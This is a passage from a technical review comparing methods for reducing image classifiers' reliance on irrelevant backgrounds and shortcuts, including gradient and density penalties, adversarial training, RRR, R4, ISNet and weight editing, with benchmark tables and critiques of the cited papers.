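Yang and colleagues compared these methods on the same small MLP. They also tried SoftPlus, a smooth replacement for the ReLU, and a Hessian penalty, which discourages large second derivatives and so keeps the gradient from changing quickly. The last two columns give accuracy under 20-step PGD attacks. The L2 attack limits the total change to the image, and the L∞ attack limits the change to each pixel.

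| Training | Leakage | Change in leakage | Accuracy | Under L2 attack | Under L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.657 | – | 99.12% | 73.57% | 0.00% |
| SoftPlus | 3.533 | −3% | 98.52% | 67.95% | 0.02% |
| Hessian penalty | 4.258 | +16% | 98.48% | 80.06% | 0.00% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 3.461 | −5% | 94.56% | 83.46% | 21.14% |
| IG penalty | 3.497 | −4% | 92.87% | 82.11% | 22.73% |
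| Density penalty | 2.259 | −38% | 93.05% | 85.41% | 29.36% |
| Adversarial, FGSM | 3.324 | −9% | 99.02% | 87.48% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 2.313 | −37% | 98.97% | 92.75% | 28.05% |

The IG penalty lowered leakage by only about 4%, while accuracy fell by 6.25 points, raising the error rate about eightfold, from 0.88% to 7.13%. The input-gradient penalty lowered leakage slightly more and accuracy slightly less.

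The density penalty lowered accuracy about as much as the IG penalty but reduced leakage far more. PGD training achieved 96% of the density penalty's reduction in leakage while lowering accuracy by only 0.15 points, about a fortieth as much. Yang and colleagues recommend adversarial training for defending against attacks when there is enough computing power. On these figures, it is also the better choice for reducing leakage on BlockMNIST. They say their penalty takes less time to train and does not depend on a particular kind of perturbation.

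PGD training may reduce accuracy less than a gradient penalty does because it discourages only the responses that an attacker can exploit, while a gradient penalty discourages every steep response, including the response to the digit. In the earlier ten-coordinate example, the classifier with thresholds did not respond to small changes in the empty coordinates but still responded steeply to the coordinate with the signal.

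Yang and colleagues infer from the failures of SoftPlus and the Hessian penalty that high curvature doesn't cause leakage. The earlier function s + 2(n₁ − n₂) also supports this. It has a leakage score of 2.83 but no curvature, so a Hessian penalty would leave it unchanged.

#### How reliable are the differences?

The table gives a single value for each method, with no indication of how much the results vary between training runs. Yang and colleagues' three implementations of the density penalty give some idea. Computing the exponentials directly can cause numerical overflow, so they also computed the density gradient from the identity

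$$\log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)} = f_i(x) - \log p(i \mid x)$$

which holds for any class i. One version takes the gradients of the two terms on the right and subtracts them. A faster version subtracts the terms first and then takes one gradient. Yang and colleagues call the faster version an approximation based on Taylor series, but it is exact, because the gradient of a difference is always the difference of the gradients.

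All three implementations therefore compute the same penalty. Yet the MLP's leakage was 2.259 with the direct version, 2.289 with the stable one and 2.483 with the faster one. The differences presumably come from numerical errors, details of the code, or chance in training. The gap between the highest and lowest values is 0.22, which is larger than the 0.16 by which the IG penalty reduced leakage.

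*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* measured the IG penalty again in 2026. Leakage fell 5%, from 3.597 to 3.417, and accuracy fell from 99.17% to 94.14%. This second reduction in leakage makes it less likely that the first was due to chance, although the two papers share three authors.

The density penalty reduces the leakage score by more than noise of this size is likely to explain. Some of the reduction could still come from smaller logits, since the score shrinks with them and neither paper reports their size.

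The 2024 paper's supplement repeats the comparison on two convolutional networks. Each cell gives the leakage score, with accuracy in brackets.

| Network | Standard | Input-gradient penalty | Density penalty, stable | Density penalty, faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 3.657 (99.12%) | 3.461 (94.56%) | 2.289 (93.45%) | 2.483 (94.22%) |
| VGG11 | 3.418 (99.18%) | 3.792 (97.35%) | 2.878 (96.63%) | 2.899 (97.74%) |
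| ResNet-18 | 4.113 (99.48%) | 3.969 (97.94%) | 3.057 (99.16%) | 3.408 (96.29%) |

The density penalty reduced leakage on all three networks, but by a smaller percentage on the convolutional ones. The input-gradient penalty made leakage worse on VGG11. The loss of accuracy from the density penalty varied a lot. On ResNet-18 it was 0.3 points with the stable version and 3.2 points with the faster one, even though the two versions are mathematically identical.

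Yang and colleagues also replaced the L2 norm in the density penalty with norms from L1.2 to L2.8. Lower norms reduced leakage more, while higher norms gave better accuracy and more resistance to attacks. An engineer can therefore choose the norm based on how much leakage they will accept for better accuracy.

### Which IG penalty did they use?

The 2024 paper calls the IG penalty "IG-SUM" in its table and most of its text, but "IG-Norm" where it discusses the penalty's results. The text of the 2026 paper uses "IG-SUM". Chen and colleagues have no objective called IG-SUM. Their two objectives are IG-NORM, which uses the ordinary loss on the original image, and IG-SUM-NORM, which uses the loss on the altered image. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) shows the difference by writing them side by side.

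Yang and colleagues seem to have used something close to IG-NORM. Their table lists the penalty as an addition to standard training. IG-SUM-NORM includes the adversarial loss, so its results would probably look more like those of PGD training, which had much lower leakage and an accuracy of 98.97%. The plain sum with a weight of 1 would be the same as adversarial training.

Yang and colleagues used an L2 norm for all the penalties to make the comparison fair, whereas both of Chen and colleagues' objectives use L1, so whichever objective they chose, they tested a modified version. Their released code should show the exact loss function. For now, the results are evidence about one IG-based penalty and shouldn't count against both of the original objectives. IG-NORM lowered accuracy by less than half a point on ordinary MNIST, so the six-point drop on BlockMNIST may depend on the network or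 on the strength of the penalty.

### Spurious features that predict the label

Unlike the null block, many real backgrounds carry information about the label, so Yang and colleagues also tested their penalty on two datasets with spurious features.

In CelebA-Hair, the network has to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so a network can use gender as a shortcut. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, and the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images.

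The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on the group of images where it does worst. Each group combines a label with a spurious feature, such as blond men or waterbirds on land. This measure breaks the link between the shortcut and the label, so it tests the network's behaviour without an attribution map.

Yang and colleagues compared their penalty with Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with a high loss, and with score matching, which trains the network's implicit density to match the data. All the networks were ResNet-34s.

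| Training | CelebA-Hair, worst group | CelebA-Hair, overall | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.90 ± 8.69% | 94.90% | 62.90 ± 0.10% | 87.70% |
| Group DRO | 59.44 ± 5.98% | 94.96% | 63.60 ± 0.17% | 87.60% |
| Score matching | 59.78 ± 7.56% | 93.46% | 58.19 ± 1.55% | 85.64% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 82.66 ± 3.63% | 92.12% | 58.18 ± 1.22% | 85.50% |
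| Density penalty | 85.62 ± 5.36% | 92.30% | 63.78 ± 2.83% | 86.48% |
| Density penalty with Group DRO | 82.98 ± 4.69% | 93.62% | 73.82 ± 2.27% | 90.52% |

On CelebA-Hair, the density penalty raised worst-group accuracy by almost 36 points and lowered overall accuracy by 2.6 points. The input-gradient penalty did nearly as well, and the difference is smaller than the reported spread. These results therefore give little reason to think that considering all the classes was the decisive improvement.

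The density penalty alone barely helped on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose by 0.9 points, well within the spread of 2.8, and overall accuracy fell by 1.2. Only the combination with Group DRO gave a clear gain, about 11 points. Waterbirds is the more relevant of the two datasets for leakage onto backgrounds, because its spurious feature is the background, while the other dataset's is gender, which shows in the face and hair.

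Two details of the training complicate the comparison. Yang and colleagues balanced the groups in every training batch, so even the networks without Group DRO benefited from information about the spurious feature. They also used a different learning rate for the networks with penalties. This may have contributed to the gain on CelebA-Hair, but it can't explain all of it, since score matching used the same rate and gained much less.

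### Does adversarial training make networks use the background more?

PGD training reduced leakage on BlockMNIST, but it seems to have the opposite effect on photographs. In Moayeri and colleagues' noise experiments on RIVAL10, adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity of any model group, much lower than standard ResNets. Relative to noise on the object, noise in the background reduced their performance more than it did for the other groups.

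Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, followed this up with 20 existing adversarially trained ResNets. Half were trained against L2 attacks and half against L∞ attacks, with five attack sizes for each.

One of their tests used ImageNet-9, in which each object appears on a new background, taken either from another image of the same class or from an image of a random class. The drop in accuracy from the first kind of background to the second shows how much a network relies on the background. Nine of the ten networks trained against L2 attacks had a larger drop than standard networks, but only five of the ten trained against L∞ attacks did. For a ResNet50 trained against the strongest L2 attacks, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet50.

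On Waterbirds, each network's features were kept fixed and only a new final layer was trained. All ten L2 networks and six of the ten L∞ networks lost more accuracy than the standard network when the background didn't match the bird.

#### Why it might happen

A small linear example shows why this happens. Suppose the object s and the background b both equal the label y, which is 1 or −1. The model is f = u·s + v·b, which predicts y exactly when u + v = 1. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can change the output by ε√(u² + v²). This is ε if the model uses only the object, but 0.71ε if it weights the object and the background equally, because the attacker has to divide the budget between them. Adversarial training against L2 attacks therefore shifts half the weight to the background.

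An L∞ attacker can change both inputs by the full ε, so spreading the weight across them doesn't help. But if the background varies on a larger scale, say b = 3y, the model can predict y from b alone with a weight of 1/3. The attacker can then change the output by only ε/3, so using the background is again safer. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi derive the adversarial loss for a more general linear model with random data and find the same pattern when they minimise it numerically.

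If b is instead unrelated to the label, like a null block, putting weight on it adds errors and gives the attacker another way to change the output, so the best weight is zero. By the same argument, adversarial training should reduce reliance on a null block and increase reliance on an informative background, so the BlockMNIST results and the background tests don't contradict each other.

#### A conflicting result on photographs

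In *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) also studied photographs but found that adversarial training moved attribution towards the object. The preceding explanation doesn't cover this result. They drew masks by hand for 1,200 photographs from STL-10, a ten-class dataset, and divided the average attribution of the object's pixels by the average for the background's. This ratio was higher for PGD-trained networks than for standard ones with five of six attribution methods, including IG but not Guided Backprop.

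Santos and colleagues recognise the apparent conflict with the RIVAL10 study. They object that it reports no uncertainty estimates for its comparison of models and seems to have tested few settings for adversarially trained ResNets. The follow-up study included 20 networks, which largely resolves the second objection.

The two sides measured different things. Santos and colleagues measured where the attribution falls, while the other researchers changed the background and recorded what happened to the accuracy. A linear model shows how these can move in opposite directions. Suppose that the object contributes 20 to the logit in both of these networks:

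| Network | Background attributions | Background share, absolute | Change in logit from blanking the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +10 and −9 | 49% | 1 |
| Adversarially trained | +3 | 13% | 3 |

The adversarially trained network has the cleaner attribution map, but its logit depends three times as much on the background taken as a whole. This would happen if adversarial training removed noisy contributions that mostly cancel out and strengthened a few that don't. The RIVAL10 study offers some support for this, since its noise tests revealed trends that weren't visible in attribution maps alone.

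The networks also learned from different images, so the difference in measures may not be the whole explanation. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) cites the finding that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features, as well as a study of ImageNet which found that this reliance depends more on the training data than on the training method. Replacing the backgrounds in Santos and colleagues' photographs and measuring the change in accuracy would show whether their cleaner maps came with less reliance on the background.

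## Reducing leakage when the irrelevant region is known

An engineer who knows which part of an image is irrelevant can train the network to ignore that part without changing its response to the object. This requires either a mask that marks the irrelevant pixels or a copy of the image without them. Most of the methods below reduce a gradient or an attribution inside the marked region. A small attribution doesn't guarantee that the network ignores the region, so the most convincing results come from tests that change the region and check whether the predictions change.

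### Right for the right reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the basic method, now often shortened to RRR. Someone supplies a mask A for each training image, which is 1 on the irrelevant pixels and 0 elsewhere. The loss for one image is

$$-\log p_y + \lambda_1 \sum_d \Big(A_d\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d} \sum_k \log p_k\Big)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

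Here p_k is the probability of class k, y is the correct class, d indexes the pixels and θ is the vector of weights. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second penalises the gradient inside the mask, and the third is weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Images without a mask have A = 0, so the second term is zero for them.

Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding large gradients on the relevant pixels instead, because a good model can have small gradients far from its decision boundary and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be.

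With two classes, the penalised derivative equals (1 − 2p) times the difference between the slopes of the two logits, where p is the probability of the first class. When p is 99%, the factor is −0.98, so the penalty still works on images that the network classifies confidently, even though the gradient of the ordinary loss nearly vanishes on them, as the previous section showed.

To test the method, Ross and colleagues made Decoy MNIST, in which each digit has a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small network that reached 96% on ordinary MNIST test images reached only 55% on these, so it had been using the squares. When the masks covered the squares during training, test accuracy returned to the ordinary MNIST level. Because the shade doesn't reveal the digit in the test images, this recovery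 is evidence about the network's behaviour.

The penalty strength, λ₁, is hard to choose. Engineers normally choose such settings by accuracy on held-out images, but those images usually contain the same shortcut as the training set, so using the shortcut raises accuracy. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal. If λ₁ is much too large, the network doesn't learn from the labels and does no better than guessing.

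### When the gradient is zero but the region decides the answer

The RRR penalty checks the gradient only at the training images themselves. Suppose a patch has brightness n = 0 in every training image of one class and n = 1 in every image of the other, and the network computes

$$f(n) = \max(-1,\ \min(1,\ 4n - 2))$$

where a positive output means the second class.

| Brightness n | Output | Gradient |
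|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.8 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The patch alone decides every prediction, and changing it from 0 to 1 reverses the prediction. But the gradient is zero at both values, which are the only ones that occur in training, so the penalty is zero too.

This solution would have been harder to learn on Decoy MNIST, where the squares have ten shades about a tenth of the brightness range apart, because the output would have to be flat at each shade and change sharply between them. Still, Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients give only a first-order approximation of a model and can be zero far from the decision boundary.

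One remedy is to train the model so that its output changes little when the region changes. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) does this in two ways. PGD-Ex searches for the change to the region's pixels that raises the loss most and trains on the result. IBP-Ex computes a range that is certain to contain the logits for every allowed change and trains on the worst case in that range. The paper recommends IBP-Ex only for small networks and combines each method with a gradient penalty.

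### R4: penalising the gradient around the image

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient penalty but apply it to altered copies of the image as well. They call the method "robustly right for the right reasons", or R4. Its loss is

$$\ell(x, y) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| < \varepsilon} \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\|_2$$

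The mask m is 1 on irrelevant pixels, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and ξ is a change of size less than ε. The penalty is the largest masked gradient that any such change to the masked region can produce. In the example above, the penalty is 4 if ε is 0.3 but still zero if ε is 0.2, so the method detects this shortcut only when ε is large enough to reach the slope.

If the masked gradient never exceeds δ within this range, changing the region by up to ε changes the output by at most δε, because a function can change by at most its steepest slope times the distance. Ghitu and colleagues give a looser limit, δε(1 + ε/2). Their proof assumes that limiting the gradient also limits the second derivatives, which is false for a function with small, rapid ripples. Their limit still holds because it is larger than δε.

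#### Three ways to approximate the maximum

Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so Ghitu and colleagues offer three approximations.

Rand-R4 tries random changes to the masked pixels and keeps the worst one. At n = 0 with ε = 0.3, one in 12 random changes lands on the slope, so at least one of ten tries would land there about 58% of the time.

Adv-R4 searches step by step for the change that most alters the gradient, much as an adversarial attack searches for one that alters the prediction. This works only if the gradient varies near the starting point. In the example, the gradient is constant around n = 0, so the search would have no direction to follow and would stay where it started.

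Cert-R4 passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers, and obtains a range that must contain the gradient for every allowed change. This range can be wider than the gradient's true range. For example, if the network builds f from two ReLU units and ε is 0.8, the computed range at n = 0 is −4 to 4, although the true gradient is never negative. In deep networks, the ranges can become too wide to be useful.

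The printed formulas for the three versions don't quite match the loss. The loss penalises the size of the masked gradient, while the formulas measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the original image. For f = s + 5n, the gradient with respect to n is 5 everywhere, so the loss would penalise it but the formulas would give zero. The released code should show which quantity the experiments used.

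#### Results on four datasets

DecoyDERM puts coloured patches in the corners of skin images, following Decoy MNIST. ISIC is the archive of skin lesion images in which many benign lesions have calibration patches beside them. Plant contains microscope images of leaves, and networks tend to use the solution around the leaf. Each cell gives accuracy averaged over groups of images, then accuracy on the worst group, both in percent.

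| Training | Decoy MNIST | DecoyDERM | ISIC | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.89 / 22.39 | 50.32 / 48.39 | 82.02 / 51.66 | 70.83 / 52.53 |
| RRR | 92.22 / 85.43 | 68.44 / 68.32 | 72.53 / 63.00 | 74.53 / 64.80 |
| RRR with SmoothGrad | 93.31 / 85.28 | 70.95 / 70.78 | 86.17 / 64.59 | 69.83 / 61.86 |
| IBP-Ex with RRR | 93.07 / 88.05 | 70.15 / 70.13 | 83.33 / 70.91 | 76.48 / 75.97 |
| Rand-R4 | 93.29 / 88.92 | 71.13 / 69.47 | 87.28 / 78.15 | 67.23 / 66.45 |
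| Adv-R4 | 93.47 / 89.51 | 72.26 / 70.47 | 85.65 / 66.65 | 79.58 / 79.20 |
| Cert-R4 | 97.02 / 94.70 | 78.24 / 78.11 | 85.39 / 71.52 | 82.72 / 82.25 |

Cert-R4 did best on three of the datasets, and Rand-R4 did best on ISIC. These figures measure the models' behaviour, and they show no trade-off between accuracy and ignoring the irrelevant region. Cert-R4 had higher average and worst-group accuracy than standard training on all four datasets.

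R4 didn't always beat the simpler penalty, RRR. On Plant, RRR averaged 74.53% and Rand-R4 67.23%. RRR with SmoothGrad did better than Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 on the worst group in DecoyDERM, and had a better average than Adv-R4 and Cert-R4 on ISIC. Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs, which was 29 points for Rand-R4's worst group on Plant. Some of R4's wins are also smaller than this variation. On ISIC, Cert-R4 did only 0.6 points better on the worst group than IBP-Ex with RRR, and its result varied by 9 points between runs.

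RRR's result on ISIC shows why a small gradient inside the mask isn't enough. RRR lowered average accuracy by 9.5 points, yet it scored best on the ratio of how much the gradient can vary inside the mask to how much it can vary outside. Ghitu and colleagues point out that both quantities were close to zero, about 0.002, because the network had become insensitive to the whole image.

They also fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on photographs from Salient ImageNet, which has masks of features that people judged spurious. They measured relative core sensitivity, which compares the effect of disturbing the object's own features with that of disturbing the masked ones. Adv-R4 raised it from 48.48 to 68.51 and left accuracy at 99.10%. RRR raised it only to 51.56 and lowered accuracy to 95.53%. Like Moayeri and colleagues' noise test, this measure involves changing the image.

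#### How much of the credit belongs to weight decay?

On Decoy MNIST, Ghitu and colleagues found that the accuracy of the older methods depended strongly on the amount of weight decay and hardly at all on the number of masked images. Some of the gains that earlier papers credit to masks may therefore come from keeping the weights small. Weight decay doesn't explain the original RRR result, because Ross and colleagues used the same amount with and without masks.

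Cert-R4 reached its Decoy MNIST accuracy without weight decay, but adding or removing layers made its accuracy drop quickly. An engineer might therefore have to retune it for each new network.

### ISNet: penalising relevance instead of gradients

RRR also has trouble with deep networks and large images. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, replaced the gradient with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Their method, ISNet, minimises

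$$(1 - P)\,L_{\text{class}} + P\,L_{\text{LRP}}$$

L_class is the ordinary loss, L_LRP grows with the size of the relevance on the background, and P, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two losses. A mask of the object identifies the background during training. The trained network needs no mask and runs as fast as an ordinary classifier.

ISNet computes an LRP map for every class because a background mark can determine the prediction by lowering the logits of the other classes, which the map for the predicted class wouldn't show.

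#### Adding, removing and swapping a shape

Bassi and colleagues added a different shape (a square, triangle or circle) for each of three dog breeds to the background of photographs. They tested the networks on images with the same shapes, with no shapes and with the shapes swapped between breeds. The scores are average F1, which combines precision and recall (1 is perfect). GAIN penalises Grad-CAM maps, and the segmentation pipeline uses one network to erase the background and another to classify what is left.

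| Training | Same shapes | No shapes | Swapped shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 |
| GAIN | 0.935 | 0.445 | 0.100 |
| RRR | 0.851 | 0.548 | 0.299 |
| Segmentation pipeline | 0.519 | 0.519 | 0.518 |
| ISNet | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.548 |
| Standard, trained without shapes | – | 0.556 | – |

ISNet's score stayed the same whatever happened to the shapes, which is good behavioural evidence that it didn't use them. It scored almost the same as a standard network trained without the shapes, which got 0.556 on images without them. The standard network trained with the shapes scored 0.926 on images with the same shapes, but the difference came from the shortcut.

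A test on facial attributes had the same outcome. ISNet scored 0.807 in all three conditions, while the standard network's score fell from 0.974 to 0.398.

Bassi and colleagues also trained networks to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Images of different diseases came from different hospitals, so text and other marks outside the lungs could reveal the diagnosis. On X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images, ISNet scored 0.773, RRR 0.550 and a standard network 0.546. For tuberculosis, the scores were 0.738, 0.663 and 0.566. These gains suggest that ISNet relied less on the background, but other differences between hospitals could also have affected them. Unlike the experiment with shapes, this test did not alter the background of individual X-rays.

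#### A cleaner map without better behaviour

*Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli, 2024) discusses why the other penalties fail. RRR worked well on small MNIST images with white background pixels whose positions were linked to the digit. Removing those pixels lowered its accuracy by only 0.3 points. But on photographs of 120 dog breeds, with a number in the background that revealed the breed, its AUROC fell from 0.941 to 0.569. According to Bassi and colleagues, training had reduced the RRR penalty by shrinking all the gradients instead of making the network focus on the dogs.

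GAIN withstood the numbers but failed on the COVID-19 X-rays, where it scored 0.466, below the standard network. Bassi and colleagues explain that GAIN's Grad-CAM maps had come to hide the background's influence, which lowered the penalty without removing the influence. They call this spurious mapping and say LRP is immune to it. Their experiments contain no case of it under LRP, but that doesn't prove immunity. LRP maps can also be wrong, as they were for the ResNet18 on BlockMNIST, so a clean LRP map alone wouldn't show that ISNet ignores the background.

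#### Training with many classes

ISNet's training time grows with the number of classes because each image needs a map for each class. Bassi and colleagues estimated that training with 120 breeds would take about two months, so they designed three faster versions.

The Stochastic ISNet computes one map per image, for a randomly chosen class, which is the winning class half the time. The Selective ISNet also computes one map, which explains ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the least likely class. This quantity depends on every logit. The Dual ISNet propagates the relevance of all the logits together. Because positive relevance from one logit can then cancel negative relevance from another, the Dual ISNet adds a second map that counts only positive contributions.

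All three trained in about a day on the dog breeds. The Dual ISNet scored 0.905 whether the numbers were correct, absent or misleading. The Selective ISNet scored about 0.80 at first and 0.90 after the researchers also penalised background relevance inside the network's hidden layers.

### Editing a trained network

A mask is of little use to someone who has already trained a network and doesn't want to retrain it from scratch. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* changes the weights of a trained network, using as little as one image that contains the irrelevant feature and a copy of that image with the feature removed.

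The method treats a layer as a memory that turns each incoming vector, or key k, into an outgoing vector, or value v = Wk, where W is the layer's weight matrix. It repeats the following steps:

1. Run both images through the network and compare their outputs.
2. Compute IG attributions for the features of each layer, along a path from the corrupted image to the cleaned one, and use them to choose a layer.
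3. Take the key k\* that the corrupted image produces at that layer, and the value v\* that the cleaned image produces there.
4. Change the weights so that k\* leads to v\*.
5. Measure the accuracy again. Stop if the outputs for the two images are close enough, or undo the last edit if the loss of accuracy exceeds a set budget.

#### The weight update

The new weights are

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}, \qquad C = KK^{\top}$$

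K contains the keys that the layer has already learned to handle. The added matrix is one column times one row, so mathematicians say it has rank one. For a purely linear layer, the column that sends k\* exactly to v\* is

$$\Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{k^{*\top} C^{-1} k^*}$$

The matrix C preserves the layer's existing behavior. Suppose a layer adds a digit feature to a null feature, so its weights are (1, 1). A corrupted image has the key (1, 1), for which the layer outputs 2, while its cleaned copy has the key (1, 0), for which the layer outputs 1. If the layer has received nine clean keys and one corrupted key, C⁻¹k\* is (0, 1) and Λ is −1. The new weights are (1, 0), so the layer now outputs 1 for both images.

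If we left C out, the update would follow k\* itself and the weights would become (0.5, 0.5). The corrupted image would give 1 as intended, but the clean image would drop from 1 to 0.5.

This protection requires keys both with and without the irrelevant feature, and the paper's theory assumes that the network trained on both kinds of image. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that the method works on BlockMNIST, where every training image has a null block. The method can still work there because a convolutional layer receives separate keys from different parts of the image, and some of those keys contain only digit strokes.

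#### Choosing the layer

To choose a layer, the method multiplies the column of IG attributions by the row (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ and takes the square root of the sum of the resulting matrix's squared entries. This score equals the norm of the attributions times the norm of C⁻¹k\*, so it is high if the layer's features have large attributions and its editing direction is long.

The paper claims that every layer's attributions add up to the same change in output, which would make layers comparable. This doesn't hold exactly, because features inside a network may not change in a straight line even when the image does. For example, if the input is n, a hidden feature is h = n² and the output is h², moving n from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, but the paper's formula attributes only 2/3 to the feature. The method also approximates the integral with only two points, far fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan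 and colleagues recommend.

This way of choosing a layer is still useful in practice. It picked the best layer in 80% of tests on ResNet-18 and 50% on EfficientNet-B4, though the tests covered only a few networks.

#### Results on BlockMNIST

| Method | Cleaned images | Accuracy | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | – | 99.17% | 3.597 |
| IG penalty | – | 94.14% | 3.417 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 98.67% | 2.929 |
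| Editing the last layer | 1 | 98.97% | 2.655 |
| Editing the chosen layer | 1 | 99.03% | 2.417 |

Editing the chosen layer lowered the leakage score by 33% and accuracy by 0.14 points. Fine-tuning, which retrained only the last convolutional layer, used 20 times as many cleaned images and lowered the score by 19%.

This evidence rests only on attribution maps, so it doesn't show whether the edited network relies less on the null block.

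#### Results on shortcuts

For features that do predict the label, the same paper tests the model's behaviour. On ISIC, the researchers covered the coloured patches in ten images with skin from elsewhere in the same photograph, then used the original and covered versions as pairs to edit an EfficientNet-B4. They then compared accuracy on images with and without patches.

| Method | Cleaned images | Overall | Without patches | With patches | Gap in points |
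|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | – | 79.0% | 61.5% | 87.5% | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 79.5% | 62.0% | 83.0% | 21.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 80.5% | 53.0% | 64.5% | 11.5 |
| Editing the last layer | 10 | 79.5% | 60.0% | 64.5% | 4.5 |
| Editing the chosen layer | 10 | 80.0% | 61.0% | 62.5% | 1.5 |

The gap closed because accuracy on images with patches fell by 25 points, while accuracy on images without them stayed about the same. This is expected when a network stops using a shortcut, but it also means the edit didn't make the network better at recognising lesions. A more demanding test would be to paste patches beside malignant lesions, as Nauta and colleagues did, and count how many of those lesions the edited network misses.

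The same method nearly removed the CIFAR-10 classifier's reliance on an added logo. An edit with 20 cleaned images cut the accuracy gap between images with and without the logo from 5.58 points to 0.12 and changed overall accuracy by 0.01. Fine-tuning with the same number of images increased the gap to 10.65 points.

On Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut, editing with ten cleaned images raised worst-group accuracy from 62.90% to 69.18% and left overall accuracy at about 87.7%. Yang and colleagues' density penalty alone, which uses no cleaned images, raised worst-group accuracy only to 63.78%.

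### What masks and cleaned images cost

The table compares the annotation that some of these results needed with the change in accuracy.

| Method and data | Annotation | Change in accuracy or score | Evidence of less reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR, Decoy MNIST | A mask for each training image | 55% to about 96% on random shades | Behaviour |
| Rand-R4, ISIC | Masks for benign images with patches | 51.66% to 78.15% in the worst group | Behaviour |
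| ISNet, three dog breeds | A mask for each training image | F1 of 0.071 to 0.548 with swapped shapes | Behaviour |
| Editing, ISIC | 10 cleaned images | 79.0% to 80.0% overall | Behaviour |
| Editing, BlockMNIST | 1 cleaned image | 99.17% to 99.03% | Attribution only |

On BlockMNIST, using the known irrelevant region preserved only slightly more accuracy than the best method that doesn't need it. That method, adversarial training with PGD, lowered the leakage score by 37% and accuracy by 0.15 points without any cleaned images. Editing is more appealing on this dataset to someone who wants to avoid a new training run. Masks and cleaned images are more useful when the irrelevant region predicts the label, because adversarial training can then increase a network's reliance on that region.

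The number of masks needed depends on the task. Ross and colleagues used an artificial dataset of tiny colour images in which either of two rules predicted the label. They needed masks on roughly 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, to switch a network from one rule to the other, but only 50 when they included masked images in every training batch. Ghitu and colleagues found that R4 could work with masks on 20% of the training images.

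They also found that the accuracy of the masks mattered more than their number. Masks that were too large did the most damage because they also suppressed the network's response to the object, while masks that were too small did little harm. An annotator who is unsure where the object ends should therefore leave the uncertain pixels out of the mask.

People don't have to draw every mask by hand. For ISNet, Bassi and colleagues used a network trained in another study to outline the lungs, and a general segmentation network to turn the boxes around the dogs into masks. This makes it practical to create a mask for every image, but only where a network can already find the object. Cleaning the ISIC images took manual work, though only on a few photographs.

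Ross and colleagues also tried to do without annotation. They trained one network, marked the pixels where its gradients were largest, and trained a second network with a penalty on those pixels. On Decoy MNIST, the second network matched the accuracy of a network trained on images without the squares. But the procedure only produces networks that use different features, and an expert still has to decide which network uses the right features.

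A mask can also cover a relevant region, such as the wall that helps a model correct for shadows. When a dataset has several shortcuts, suppressing only the marked ones can make a network rely more on the others. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave it to whoever makes the masks to find all the shortcuts.
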